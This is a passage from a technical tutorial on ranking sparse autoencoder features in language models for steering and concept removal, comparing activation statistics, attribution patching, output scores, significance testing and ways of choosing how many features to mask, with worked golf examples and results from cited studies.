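The size of the prompt set also matters. Wang and colleagues compared steering with their selected SAE features to steering with the plain difference between the model's internal vectors, which doesn't require an SAE. On one safety benchmark, the selected features worked slightly worse with fewer than 32 examples and clearly better with more. Imprecise firing rates may partly explain the weaker results on small sets. With four examples on each side, a firing rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.

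### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much a feature's activation reveals about which set a prompt came from. If Z is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't, and Y is the prompt's set, it is:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log₂ [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of z and y. The result is 0 bits if the feature is equally likely to be active in both sets. With two sets of equal size, it is 1 bit if the feature is active in every golf prompt and in no other prompt. The formula can also use several levels of activation instead of just active and inactive.

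The next table compares three scores for the four features from the first golf table and two new features. One new feature is active on a random half of all prompts. The other, a tennis feature, is active on 2 percent of the golf prompts and 80 percent of the matched prompts. The SAIF scores apply when the researcher pairs the prompts at random.

| Feature | Firing-rate difference | SAIF score | Mutual information (bits) |
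|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| The word "green" | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Putting | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Sport | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Active at random | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Tennis | −0.78 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Mutual information has no sign, so the tennis feature scores as high as the golf feature. When the tennis feature is active, the prompt is probably *not* about golf, which is also information about the prompt's set. Removing the highest-scoring features would therefore remove tennis along with golf. Also checking that each feature is more active on the target set avoids this.

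*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) uses mutual information to find features linked to how a model behaves when its stored knowledge conflicts with the text in its prompt. It ranks the features by mutual information and keeps the top ones until they reach a chosen share of the total. That share ranged from 0.01 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.07 for Llama 3 8B. A few features had relatively high mutual information, especially in Gemma.

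Sampling error is a problem for any rule based on the total. An estimate of mutual information is never negative, so chance differences push it upwards. With 200 prompts, a feature unrelated to the concept will have an average estimate of roughly 0.004 bits. This is trivial for one feature, but 5,000 such features add up to about 18 bits, more than thirty times the score of the golf feature. The number of features that make up a given share of the total would therefore depend on how many prompts the researcher used.

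In a comparison of four selection methods, Liu and colleagues found that no method steered the model best on every task.

### Cohen's d and ROC-AUC

A difference of 1.0 is impressive if a feature's activation hardly varies between prompts, and unremarkable if it varies a lot. Cohen's d takes this into account by dividing the difference of means by the pooled standard deviation s:

d = (mean on target − mean on matched) / s

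When both sets have the same number of prompts, s is the square root of the average of the two sets' variances. If feature B has a standard deviation of 2.5 in each set, its d is only 0.4.

For sparse features, d largely reflects how often a feature is active. If a feature is active in a share p of the target prompts, always with the same strength, and in none of the matched prompts, its d is √(2p / (1 − p)), whatever that strength is. The putting feature, with p = 0.3, scores 0.93. Feature F, with p = 0.01, scores 0.14 and no longer comes first. Using d also removes the need to choose ε.

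Because d ignores how strongly a feature activates, it can rank a very weak feature highly. Suppose a feature has activations close to 0.05 on every golf prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and is never active on other prompts. Its d is about 7, compared with 2.8 for a feature that is active at a constant strength on 80 percent of the golf prompts. Removing the weak feature would hardly change the model's state, so it is sensible to also require a minimum difference of means.

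ROC-AUC is the probability that a random target prompt activates the feature more strongly than a random matched prompt, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the feature doesn't separate the sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The score depends only on the order of the activations, so one extreme value has little influence.

Ties are common because a sparse feature's activation is exactly zero on most prompts. The putting feature is higher on the golf prompt in 30 percent of comparisons and tied in the other 70 percent. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. If feature B's activations follow a bell curve in both sets, its AUC is 0.61. The putting feature, which activates only on golf prompts, therefore scores barely above feature B, which is shared by all sports. AUC is better for finding a single feature that covers the whole concept than for finding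 the narrow features left by feature splitting.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* ranked features by Cohen's d and took the top 100 in every experiment. Repeating the analysis with AUC and with the ratio of firing frequencies gave consistent results, so the findings didn't depend on one formula. But this check could not rule out features for words such as "wait", which can score highly on all three metrics.

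### Filters, counts and set size

Some studies use one measure to filter the features and another to rank them. Farrell and colleagues do this with firing rates on the comparison and target texts:

keep feature i if rᵢ(comparison) ≤ 0.01, then sort by rᵢ(target)

Here r is the firing rate per token and 0.01 is their example threshold. They call this rate "sparsity", although a higher value means the feature is *less* sparse.

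The rule never compares a feature's two rates directly. A feature active on 0.9 percent of comparison tokens and 1 percent of target tokens passes the filter and ranks above one active on no comparison tokens and 0.8 percent of target tokens. A feature active on 1.1 percent of comparison tokens and 20 percent of target tokens is filtered out, although it is far more closely associated with the target. Muhamed and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 1, where a threshold of 1 disables the filter. The best threshold was 0.01 for biology and 0.005 for cybersecurity, so it needs tuning for each topic.

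Ashuach and colleagues start with counts. For each feature, they count the tokens on which it is active in the target set and subtract the count for the matched set. They keep the k features with the largest difference, then apply a second test to the ratio of total activations:

ρᵢ = (sum of activations on target) / (sum of activations on matched + ε), with ρᵢ ≥ τ

Each step can remove features that the other would keep. The rare feature F would have a very large ratio, but it is active on too few tokens to be among the first k. The sports feature B might pass the first step, but its ratio of about 1.1 would fall below a threshold of, say, τ = 2.

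Both steps use totals, so the two sets need to contain about the same number of tokens. Suppose the target set has 100,000 tokens and the matched set has 50,000, and a feature is active on 2 percent of the tokens in each. Its active token counts are 2,000 and 1,000, a difference of 1,000. A real golf feature that is active on 0.8 percent of target tokens and never on the matched set has a difference of only 800, so it ranks below the first feature.

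The ratio test doesn't correct the error. If the shared feature is equally strong in both sets, its total activation is twice as large in the target set, so its ratio is 2 and it passes the threshold. Dividing every count and total by the number of tokens in its set gives the correct values, a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Drawing the same number of tokens from each set also fixes the error.

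### Mean squared activation and Fisher information

Muhamed and colleagues square the activations before averaging them. A feature's importance ratio is its mean squared activation on the target text divided by its mean squared activation on the comparison text:

importance ratio = E[fᵢ²] on target / E[fᵢ²] on comparison

Squaring gives more weight to strong activations. A feature that activates at strength 10 on 1 percent of tokens has the same mean square as one that activates at strength 2 on 25 percent of tokens, although its mean is a fifth as large. In their main biology experiment, Muhamed and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of features by this ratio, about 800 of the SAE's 16,000, then ranked them by mean squared activation on the target text and used the top 20.

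They justify the squares with an argument from Fisher information, a measure of how strongly data depend on a parameter. The first part of the argument is about the SAE. It treats the encoder as fixed and assumes that the model's vector x equals the SAE's reconstruction plus random Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of its n dimensions. The gradient of the log-probability of x with respect to the decoder direction dᵢ is then fᵢ(x − x̂)/σ². The average squared length of the noise x − x̂ is nσ², so the total Fisher information for that direction is:

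(n / σ²) · E[fᵢ²]

Under these assumptions, mean squared activation tells us how much the *reconstruction* depends on a feature's decoder direction. To connect it to the language model's output, Muhamed and colleagues need a second set of assumptions. They suppose that the output is also Gaussian, and that changing a feature's activation by an amount a shifts the average output by a · uᵢ, where uᵢ is a fixed vector for that feature. The effect must be the same in every context and in both datasets. They measure the influence of the feature by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the outputs with and without it. The average influence comes out as:

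(‖uᵢ‖² / 2σ²) · E[fᵢ²]

The term ‖uᵢ‖² is the feature's sensitivity, or how much the output changes per unit of activation. It cancels out when the researcher compares the same feature on two datasets, because it is the same for both. The importance ratio then equals the feature's influence on the target text relative to its influence on the comparison text, which is a good reason to use the ratio if the assumptions hold.

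The sensitivity doesn't cancel when we compare *different* features. Suppose one feature has a mean square of 36 and a sensitivity of 0.01, while another has a mean square of 4 and a sensitivity of 1. The second has about eleven times as much influence, but ranking by mean square puts the first one higher. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with larger activations need not have more influence than another. Yet the last step of their selection ranks different features by activation size, so the theorem supports the ratio but not the final ordering.

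The assumption of a linear effect is also doubtful. When Farrell and colleagues lowered one biology feature on a test question, the answer hardly changed between 0 and −5, then switched completely by about −20. An average over many outputs could be closer to linear than this single case.

The score may still be useful in practice. Using the same removal method for both, Muhamed and colleagues found that their selection reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 8 percent more on average than selection by firing frequency, with similar results on general knowledge. But the researcher can't measure the sensitivity uᵢ from activations alone and has to look at the output.

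### Multiple testing and shuffled labels

Any of these formulas can give some features high scores by chance. Suppose a researcher tests each of 16,384 features for significance and keeps those with a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature is equally active on both kinds of prompt. About 164 features (1 percent of 16,384) will pass even if none has any connection to golf. If the test also finds 40 real golf features, about four out of five of the selected features will be false positives. The actual number of false positives will be somewhat lower, since features that are never active can't pass.

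The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This gives 0.01 / 16,384, or about 0.0000006, which a feature has little chance of meeting when the prompt sets are small. With 20 prompts on each side, a feature for putting that is active in six golf prompts and no others has a p-value of 0.02, so it would fail even the uncorrected test. With 100 prompts on each side and the same activation rates, it would easily pass the corrected test.

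Standard tests can also give inaccurate p-values for SAE features, because many assume roughly bell-shaped data, while most activations are zero and a few are large. Shuffling the labels avoids this assumption:

1. Calculate the score of every feature with the real labels.
2. Keep the activations as they are, but assign the labels "golf" and "other sport" to the prompts at random, with the same number of each.
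3. Calculate every score again and write down the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times.
5. Find the value that the highest shuffled score exceeds in only 5 percent of the repetitions, and keep the features whose real scores are above it.

The random labels have no connection to golf, so the shuffled scores show how high a feature can score by luck. Using the highest score in each repetition corrects for the number of features. It also accounts for features that tend to be active together, such as the pieces of a split feature, whereas the Bonferroni correction treats them as separate tests.

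Suppose that in the golf example the highest shuffled difference of means exceeds 1.2 in 5 percent of the repetitions. Features A (5.8), C (1.4) and D (2.5) pass because their differences are above 1.2, while features B (1.0) and F (0.05) fail.

With a plain difference of means, the highest shuffled scores will mostly come from features with large, variable activations, and these scores set a threshold that may be too high for a weaker but more consistent feature. Cohen's d reduces this problem by putting all features on a common scale. Another option is to compare each feature only with its own shuffled scores, but that again requires correcting for 16,384 tests. At an overall significance level of 5 percent, any feature would need about 330,000 shuffles to reach the corrected threshold.

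A researcher who can tolerate a few false positives can estimate their number from the shuffled labels. If 60 features score above a threshold with the real labels and an average of 6 do with shuffled labels, about a tenth of the 60 are probably due to chance. The same check is useful for rules that select a fixed number of features. Taking the top 100 by Cohen's d returns 100 features even with shuffled labels, so the length of the list isn't evidence that the concept has 100 features.

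How the researcher should shuffle the labels depends on how the prompts were collected. The tokens in a prompt are not independent, so they should all keep the same label. Shuffling labels token by token would make the chance scores too low, and too many features would pass. For minimal pairs, the researcher should decide at random whether to swap the two labels in each pair. Prompts from the same document should share a label in each shuffle.

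A permutation test cannot produce very small p-values when the prompt sets are very small. With four prompts on each side, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so no feature can have a p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014.

Shuffling only tests whether a difference between the two sets could be due to chance. A feature that reflects a systematic difference between them, such as the one for Scottish places, will pass easily.

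## Scoring features by their effect on the output

A feature can separate golf prompts from tennis prompts perfectly and still have almost no effect on the model's output, because its direction affects the output only if later layers respond to it. After the word "putt", for example, the state encodes which word came last, but the model may make little use of that information when it predicts the next word.

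To measure an effect, the researcher needs a number m that summarises the output, such as the log-probability of "green" after "She lined up her putt on the final". The researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with the feature set to zero, and takes the difference:

effect of feature i = m(with fᵢ = 0) − m(unchanged)

A negative result means the feature was making "green" more likely. Measuring this effect for 16,000 features on 200 prompts takes 3.2 million runs of the model, so researchers usually estimate the effects first.

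### Probe attribution

The estimate is easiest when m is the output of a linear probe that reads the model's state x. Its output is P · x + c, where P is a vector of weights and c is a constant. Because x is a sum of features, the probe's output is also a sum:

P · x + c = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)(dᵢ · P) + P · b + P · ε(x) + c

Each feature contributes its activation times dᵢ · P, which is how strongly the probe responds to its decoder direction. Averaging the contribution over the golf prompts and subtracting its average over the other sports gives the score that Karvonen and colleagues used to choose features for their removal tests, TPP and SCR:

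scoreᵢ = (dᵢ · P) × (mean fᵢ on golf − mean fᵢ on other sports)

The feature scores add up to the difference between the probe's average outputs on the two sets, except for the part due to reconstruction error. For example, suppose the state has only two numbers and the probe weights are P = (2, −1).

| Feature | Decoder direction | dᵢ · P | Mean on golf | Mean on other sports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
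| Golf | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Short grass | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Sport | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Tennis | (−0.6, 0.8) | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

For the golf feature, dᵢ · P is 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 2.2, so the score is 2.2 × 2.5 = 5.5. The grass feature has the largest difference of means but a low score, because the probe barely responds to its direction. The sport feature also scores low, because it is about equally active on both sets, even though the probe responds strongly to its direction.

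The tennis feature scores 4.0 because both factors in the product are negative. It is active on the other sports, where it lowers the probe's output for golf. Karvonen and colleagues took the highest signed scores to find features that contribute to one class, but a feature like this one also gets a positive score. As with mutual information, the researcher should also check that each feature is more active on the target set.

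Probe attribution takes very little compute if the probe and the SAE use the same layer, because it needs only the stored activations. But it measures the effect on a classifier that the researcher trained, and the rest of the model may not use the information that the classifier uses.

### Attribution patching

To estimate effects on the model's own output, the researcher can replace the probe's weights with a gradient. The gradient ∇m is a vector that gives the rate at which m changes as x moves in each direction. Its dot product with dᵢ is the change in m per unit of feature i, so the estimated effect of changing the feature's activation is:

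(dᵢ · ∇m) × (new fᵢ − old fᵢ)

A single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients during training, gives ∇m, and one dot product per feature then gives all 16,000 estimates. This technique is called attribution patching. Marks and colleagues describe a version for single prompts, which sets the new activation to zero. Their version for pairs of matched prompts uses the feature's activation on the other prompt, which requires a second forward pass (an ordinary run of the model).

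The two versions can rank a shared feature very differently. Suppose the matching tennis prompt is "She steadied her serve on the final", and the researcher compares activations at the word "final". The golf feature has an activation of 6 in the golf prompt and 0.2 in the tennis prompt. The sport feature has activations of 9 and 8. Increasing either feature's activation by one unit raises the log-probability of "green" by 0.3.

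| Feature | Estimated effect of setting it to zero | Estimated effect of using its tennis value |
|---|---|---|
| Golf | −1.80 | −1.74 |
| Sport | −2.70 | −0.30 |

Setting each feature to zero ranks the sport feature first because the model depends on it to write about golf, but the model also depends on it to write about tennis. Replacing each feature's activation with its value on the tennis prompt ranks the golf feature first, because the sport feature hardly changes between the prompts. If the prompts have no natural pairs, the researcher can use each feature's mean activation on the matched set instead.

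The feature has an estimated effect at each token of a prompt. For prompts with a shared template, Marks and colleagues average the effects at each position across prompts. For other text, they sum the effects over the tokens of each prompt, then average over prompts.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Attribution patching assumes that m changes at its current rate all the way to the new activation. This is a poor assumption when the model's probability for its answer is already close to 1. Suppose the probability of "green" follows a logistic curve, rising from 0.88 when the golf feature's activation is zero to 0.9997 when it is 6. Theslope at 6 is only about 0.0003 per unit, so the estimated drop from setting the activation to zero is 0.002. The true drop is 0.119, about sixty times as large.

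Using log-probabilities instead of probabilities reduces this error. Marks and colleagues did this in their tests on verb agreement, defining m as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The estimates can still be wrong because the model's layers are also nonlinear. In Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, they found the estimates accurate for most SAE features and error terms, but too low in the first layer's MLP (the part that contains its neurons) and in the early layers of the residual stream.

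Integrated gradients improved the estimates there. The method computes the gradient at several points between the old and new activations, ten in their experiments, instead of only at the old one. In the example above, averaging the slope at ten points gives an estimated drop of 0.153, much closer to 0.119. This takes about ten times as much computation for a single SAE, and more for SAEs in several layers, because changing an early layer also changes the later ones.

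On the verb agreement tasks, fewer than 100 features and error terms selected this way accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing only a few of the selected features and error terms eliminated the performance.

### Input scores and output scores

Attribution patching needs prompts about the concept and a suitable m. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) propose a test that needs neither in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They apply the model's usual final normalisation to a feature's decoder direction, multiply the result by the output matrix, and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits. This shortcut, called the logit lens, skips the layers between the feature and the output. They compute two scores from the list.

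The input score shows whether the feature is active on the same tokens. They take 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and find the most active token in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are in the list:

S_in = (top activating tokens that are in the list) / (all top activating tokens)

The output score shows whether the feature makes the model produce those tokens. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature on the prompt. They then find the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With r as its rank, p as its probability and |V| as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the score is:

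P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(unchanged)

If amplifying a golf feature makes "golf" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.6, the feature's output score is about 0.6. The term for the unchanged model is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so one run per feature is enough.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, or 2,600 and 4,200 features respectively. In the first half of the layers, input scores were often high and output scores were near zero. This pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

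A feature for "primary" in layer 8 of the 2B model had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model produce fluent sentences about hair. A researcher who looked only at the words that activate this feature would probably not have chosen it.

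In a wider test, they amplified features and counted how many tokens from each feature's list appeared in 20 tokens of new text. The average was about 0.5 or 0.6 for all features and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did not change the average significantly. The test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens, so a test with an independent measure of success is more informative.

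### The AxBench results

AxBench is a benchmark for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept. In its original tests, SAE features performed much worse than simpler methods. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test on 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature, from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Another language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

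| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt (asking for the concept in words) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering raises scores two- to threefold over AxBench's own figures. But repeating the test without a filter already raised the scores considerably, which they attribute to different instructions or inconsistent ratings. Compared with that unfiltered run, the stricter filter multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by only 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose features failed the filter, whereas the LoRA and prompting averages include them. Filtering by output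 score helps, but prompting for the concept still works about twice as well.

All these experiments amplified features, and the results may not carry over to removal. Amplification adds a feature to a prompt where it was probably inactive, while removal subtracts it where it was active. A feature could make the model write about golf when amplified but be inactive on most golf prompts, so removing it would change little.

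A feature with a low output score can also matter to the output. An early feature that detects golf might score near zero because it doesn't directly make golf words more likely, even though later layers depend on it to recall facts about the sport. In the verb agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues, early features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural influence the verb through later features. Discarding every feature with a low output score could therefore discard some that a removal study is meant to find.

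### Effects that vary between prompts

A feature with a large effect on the output may still affect different words in different prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B with three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features and trained on the residual stream after layer 12. For every prompt on which a feature was active, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without that feature. The difference between the two outputs is a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether a feature's vectors pointed in the same direction across prompts.

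They compared two groups of features. "Value-like" features concern fixed facts, here which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. To find the pointer-like features, they kept those that were active on at least 90 percent of a task's examples and nearly as consistently across its prompt families. The four tasks were copying, labelling by trigger words, applying made-up rules, and translation.

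Only three of the 239 pointer-like selections had a consistent direction, and three more had effects confined to a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fit none of the patterns tested. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, 14 to 36 percent, depending on the SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure, but only 25 features had a single consistent direction.

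To test whether the pointer-like features affected the output, Hoang and colleagues removed each task's features together and compared the result with removing random features of similar frequency and strength, repeating the random test 20 times. In one SAE, removing nine features reduced accuracy on the labelling task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6 percent on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the smallest drop was only 4.3 points. Selection by activation frequency alone had therefore found features that affect the output, at least as groups.

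These results affect the choice of m. Suppose a golf feature helps the model recall who won a tournament. Removing it might make "Woods" less likely in one prompt and "Palmer" less likely in another. If m is the log-probability of "Woods" in every prompt, the feature's average effect will be small. If m is the log-probability of each prompt's own correct answer, the effects add up. Hoang and colleagues tested only one layer of one model, using highly structured prompts, so inconsistent directions may be less common elsewhere, but using each prompt's own answer requires nothing extra.

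### Detection and intervention

The gap between recognising a concept and changing it is not unique to SAEs. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared methods on 15 tasks and ten models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. Each task contrasts two possible words in the same context, such as "he" and "she". They built a direction for each contrast from one of three signals:

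- activation values, the model's state after it has read the word
- activation gradients, which give the change in state that would make the word more or less likely
- parameter gradients, which do the same for the model's weights

They combined the examples either by averaging the differences or by training a very small encoder and decoder, which gave six methods in total. They used ready-made SAEs as a reference.

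Their detection score is the worst result on several tests of whether the method distinguishes the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. Their intervention score averages the rise in the target word's probability when they strengthen the concept and the fall when they weaken it. Unlike the AxBench test, this score includes suppression, though not removal by ablation. They limited the intervention strength so that the model's general language score stayed within 1 percent of its original value.

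Averages of activation values were best at detection, and averages of parameter gradients were best at intervention. Activation gradients had about twice the intervention score of activation values, although both methods edit the model's state in the same way. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used all layers instead of selecting the best one. SAE features had the lowest mean intervention score, 0.050, an average change of 5 percentage points.

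The table shows three tasks for Qwen 3.5 2B. Each cell gives detection and then intervention, both multiplied by 100. In the lookup task, the model has to complete text such as "k1 = red; k2 = blue; k1 =". In the recipient task, it has to name the person who receives something.

| Method | Gender | Lookup | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 97.9 / 20.1 | 100.0 / 0.8 | 99.9 / 4.2 |
| Activation values, averaged | 100.0 / 2.0 | 99.8 / 12.1 | 100.0 / 19.8 |
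| Linear probe | 100.0 / 0.9 | 100.0 / 4.4 | 100.0 / 0.5 |
| Parameter gradients, averaged | 100.0 / 12.8 | 95.3 / 39.0 | 99.5 / 49.0 |

The SAE feature for the lookup task has perfect detection but almost no effect on the output. The probe also detects perfectly on all three tasks, yet moving the model's state along the probe's weights changes the output by less than 5 points. This is a good reason not to treat probe attribution as a measure of the effect on the model. The SAE feature for gender is an exception to this pattern, with a larger effect than the parameter gradients.

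The SAE result depends on how Drechsel and Herbold selected the features. For each layer, they took the feature with the highest mean activation on the target class after subtracting its means on the other classes and on neutral text. They then chose the layer by detection. The low scores therefore show that features selected for detection often work poorly for intervention. The study did not test how well SAE features would do if selected by a gradient.

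Part of the difference comes from which token the researcher takes activations from. At the word "she", the model has already read the word, so features active there may only detect it. An intervention has to change the model's state before "she" appears. Selecting SAE features at the preceding token raised the mean intervention score to 0.075 and lowered detection. For golf, activations at "putt" can reveal features that detect the word, but a researcher looking for features that make the model write "putt" should also examine activations at the token before it.

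### Choosing between the scores

A sensible order is to shortlist features by activation, rank the shortlist by estimated effect, and confirm the best candidates by direct ablation. The table gives the approximate compute needed for 200 prompts and one SAE with 16,000 features. The times for output scores assume 6 seconds per feature, the average that Arad and colleagues report for one A40 GPU.

| Score | All 16,000 features | Shortlist of 100 |
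|---|---|---|
| Activation scores | 200 forward passes | the same |
| Probe attribution | the stored activations, plus training a probe | the same |
| Attribution patching to zero | 200 forward and 200 backward passes | the same |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes | the same |
| Output score | 16,000 forward passes, about 27 hours | 100 forward passes, 10 minutes |
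| Direct ablation, one feature at a time | 3.2 million forward passes | 20,000 forward passes |

The shortlist's main purpose is to exclude shared features, which can have large effects on golf prompts. Saving computation matters less, because attribution patching needs little enough computation to run on every feature. The shortlist should include features with only a modest difference in activation, since they may still have a large effect.

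Estimated effects are good enough for ranking features, but the researcher should check the top ones by setting them to zero, especially in early layers and on prompts where the model is nearly certain. Removing the top features together is also useful. If the golf feature and the putting feature each give the model enough information to predict "green", removing either one alone may change almost nothing, and both will look unimportant until the researcher removes them together.

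## Turning scores into a mask

A mask gives each feature i a weight mᵢ, the share of its activation to remove:

new fᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) fᵢ

A weight of 1 sets the feature to zero, and a weight of 0 leaves it unchanged. A binary mask uses only these two values, so the researcher only decides which features to include. A soft mask also allows values in between. This suits features that are only partly about golf, but the researcher needs a rule for turning scores into weights.

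### Binary masks

The simplest rule takes the k features with the highest scores, however many features the concept has. Of the six features in the golf table, the top three by difference of means are A (golf terms), D (the word "course") and C (Scottish places). Raising k from three to four adds B (sports contests), and the mask then removes eleven times as much activation from reports on other sports.

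A fixed threshold lets the number of selected features vary, which is useful because concepts differ in how many features they have. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a study of image models, notes that a concept may be spread over several features if it has little training data or looks different from one image to the next. But a threshold chosen for one concept only works for another if their scores have a similar scale, and it may select no features. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) applies a fixed threshold to a ratio score to make a model forget individual authors. If no feature reaches the threshold, it uses the highest-scoring one. For several authors, it combines the features selected for each.

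A percentile threshold works like top k because it keeps a fixed share of the features. The 95th percentile of 16,384 features always leaves about 819. The number kept depends on which features the researcher counts. If only 2,000 are ever active on the prompts, the 95th percentile of those leaves 100. *SAeUron* (2025), a removal method for image models, tunes the percentile separately for each concept, which amounts to choosing k each time.

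*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) combines two rules in the same way as Muhamed and colleagues. It uses a percentile of the activation ratio to screen out shared features and a fixed K to limit the size of the mask.

### Choosing k on held-out prompts

To choose k, the researcher ranks the features on one set of prompts, then tries several values of k, each time removing the top k features and testing the model on a second set. The table shows invented accuracies on 200 multiple-choice questions per topic, where guessing would score 25 percent.

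| k | Golf questions | Questions about other sports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 82% |
| 1 | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 45% | 81% |
| 10 | 33% | 80% |
| 30 | 31% | 74% |
| 100 | 30% | 61% |

The sensible choice is k = 10, although the golf results alone favor k = 100. With 200 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so there is no clear gain on golf beyond k = 10, while accuracy on other sports falls by 19 points. The final result should come from a third set of prompts, because the k that did best on the second set may have done so partly by luck.

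A value of k chosen for one SAE may not suit another. Hoang and colleagues applied the same activity thresholds across three types of SAE and four tasks, and the number of features selected ranged from 4 to 78. They warn that these counts are hard to compare because the SAE types differ in sparsity and in how their features activate. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses 10 features for Gemma 2 9B and 15 for Llama 3 8B.

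Liu and colleagues tested values of k from 100 to 1,500, in steps of 100, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. They selected features with four scores: the difference of means, the SAIF score, Wang and colleagues' two-part rule, and mutual information. They then steered the models towards answering from the prompt instead of from memory, writing more positive text, or avoiding toxic language. Success usually rose quickly with k and then levelled off or fell, and it did not keep improving with any of the four scores.

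With the difference of means, Llama 2 appeared to do extremely well at avoiding toxic language, but only because it had stopped producing meaningful text. Any test of k must therefore also check the quality of the output. Liu and colleagues chose k for their main experiments from this same sweep, so their reported success rates may be somewhat optimistic.

### Adding similar features

Choosing k well doesn't help if the ranking is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested the ranking by keeping the top 50 features and drawing another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered the model better than the top 100 features.

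This shows that the top 100 is not the best possible set, but it gives little indication of how much better another set could be. On average, a random set shares 75 features with the top 100. If the features around rank 100 are about equally useful, some of the 32 sets will beat the top 100 by chance, and picking the best one afterwards would mean choosing features on the test data.

Liu and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is partly to blame, because some pieces of a split concept score highly while others don't. Their method, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), tries to recover the missing pieces:

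1. Take the 2k highest-scoring features as a pool.
2. Go down the ranking, adding each feature to a core set.
3. For each core feature, add the few features in the pool whose decoder directions are most similar to its own.
4. Stop when there are k features in total.
5. Multiply each added feature's activation by its highest cosine similarity to any core feature.

Success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and score, by an average of 1.4 points. Of these gains, 17 were significant at the 10 percent level. The largest was from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, with the difference-of-means score on toxic language in Llama 2. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved.

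A further test on toxic language in Gemma 2 suggests that similarity matters. With the difference of means, plain top k had a success rate of 68.6 percent and NIFS had 70.2 percent. Replacing the similar features with random ones from the pool gave 67.0 percent, and selecting ten times as many features gave 66.2 percent. The main results list 73.8 percent for what appears to be the same plain top-k test, so these figures are best compared only with each other.

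The similar features are not always related in meaning. A core feature for differing perspectives in relationships had neighbours for women's health at work (similarity 0.54) and programming errors (0.44). A feature for anger had neighbours for profanity (0.20) and strong negative emotions (0.19), both below 0.24, the level that Liu and colleagues consider very unlikely to arise by chance.

All these results measure steering, so they, like output scores, may not apply to removal. NIFS might still help find a putting feature that a golf ranking places too low, but the researcher would need to check each added feature on the matched set.

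### Groups of features that activate together

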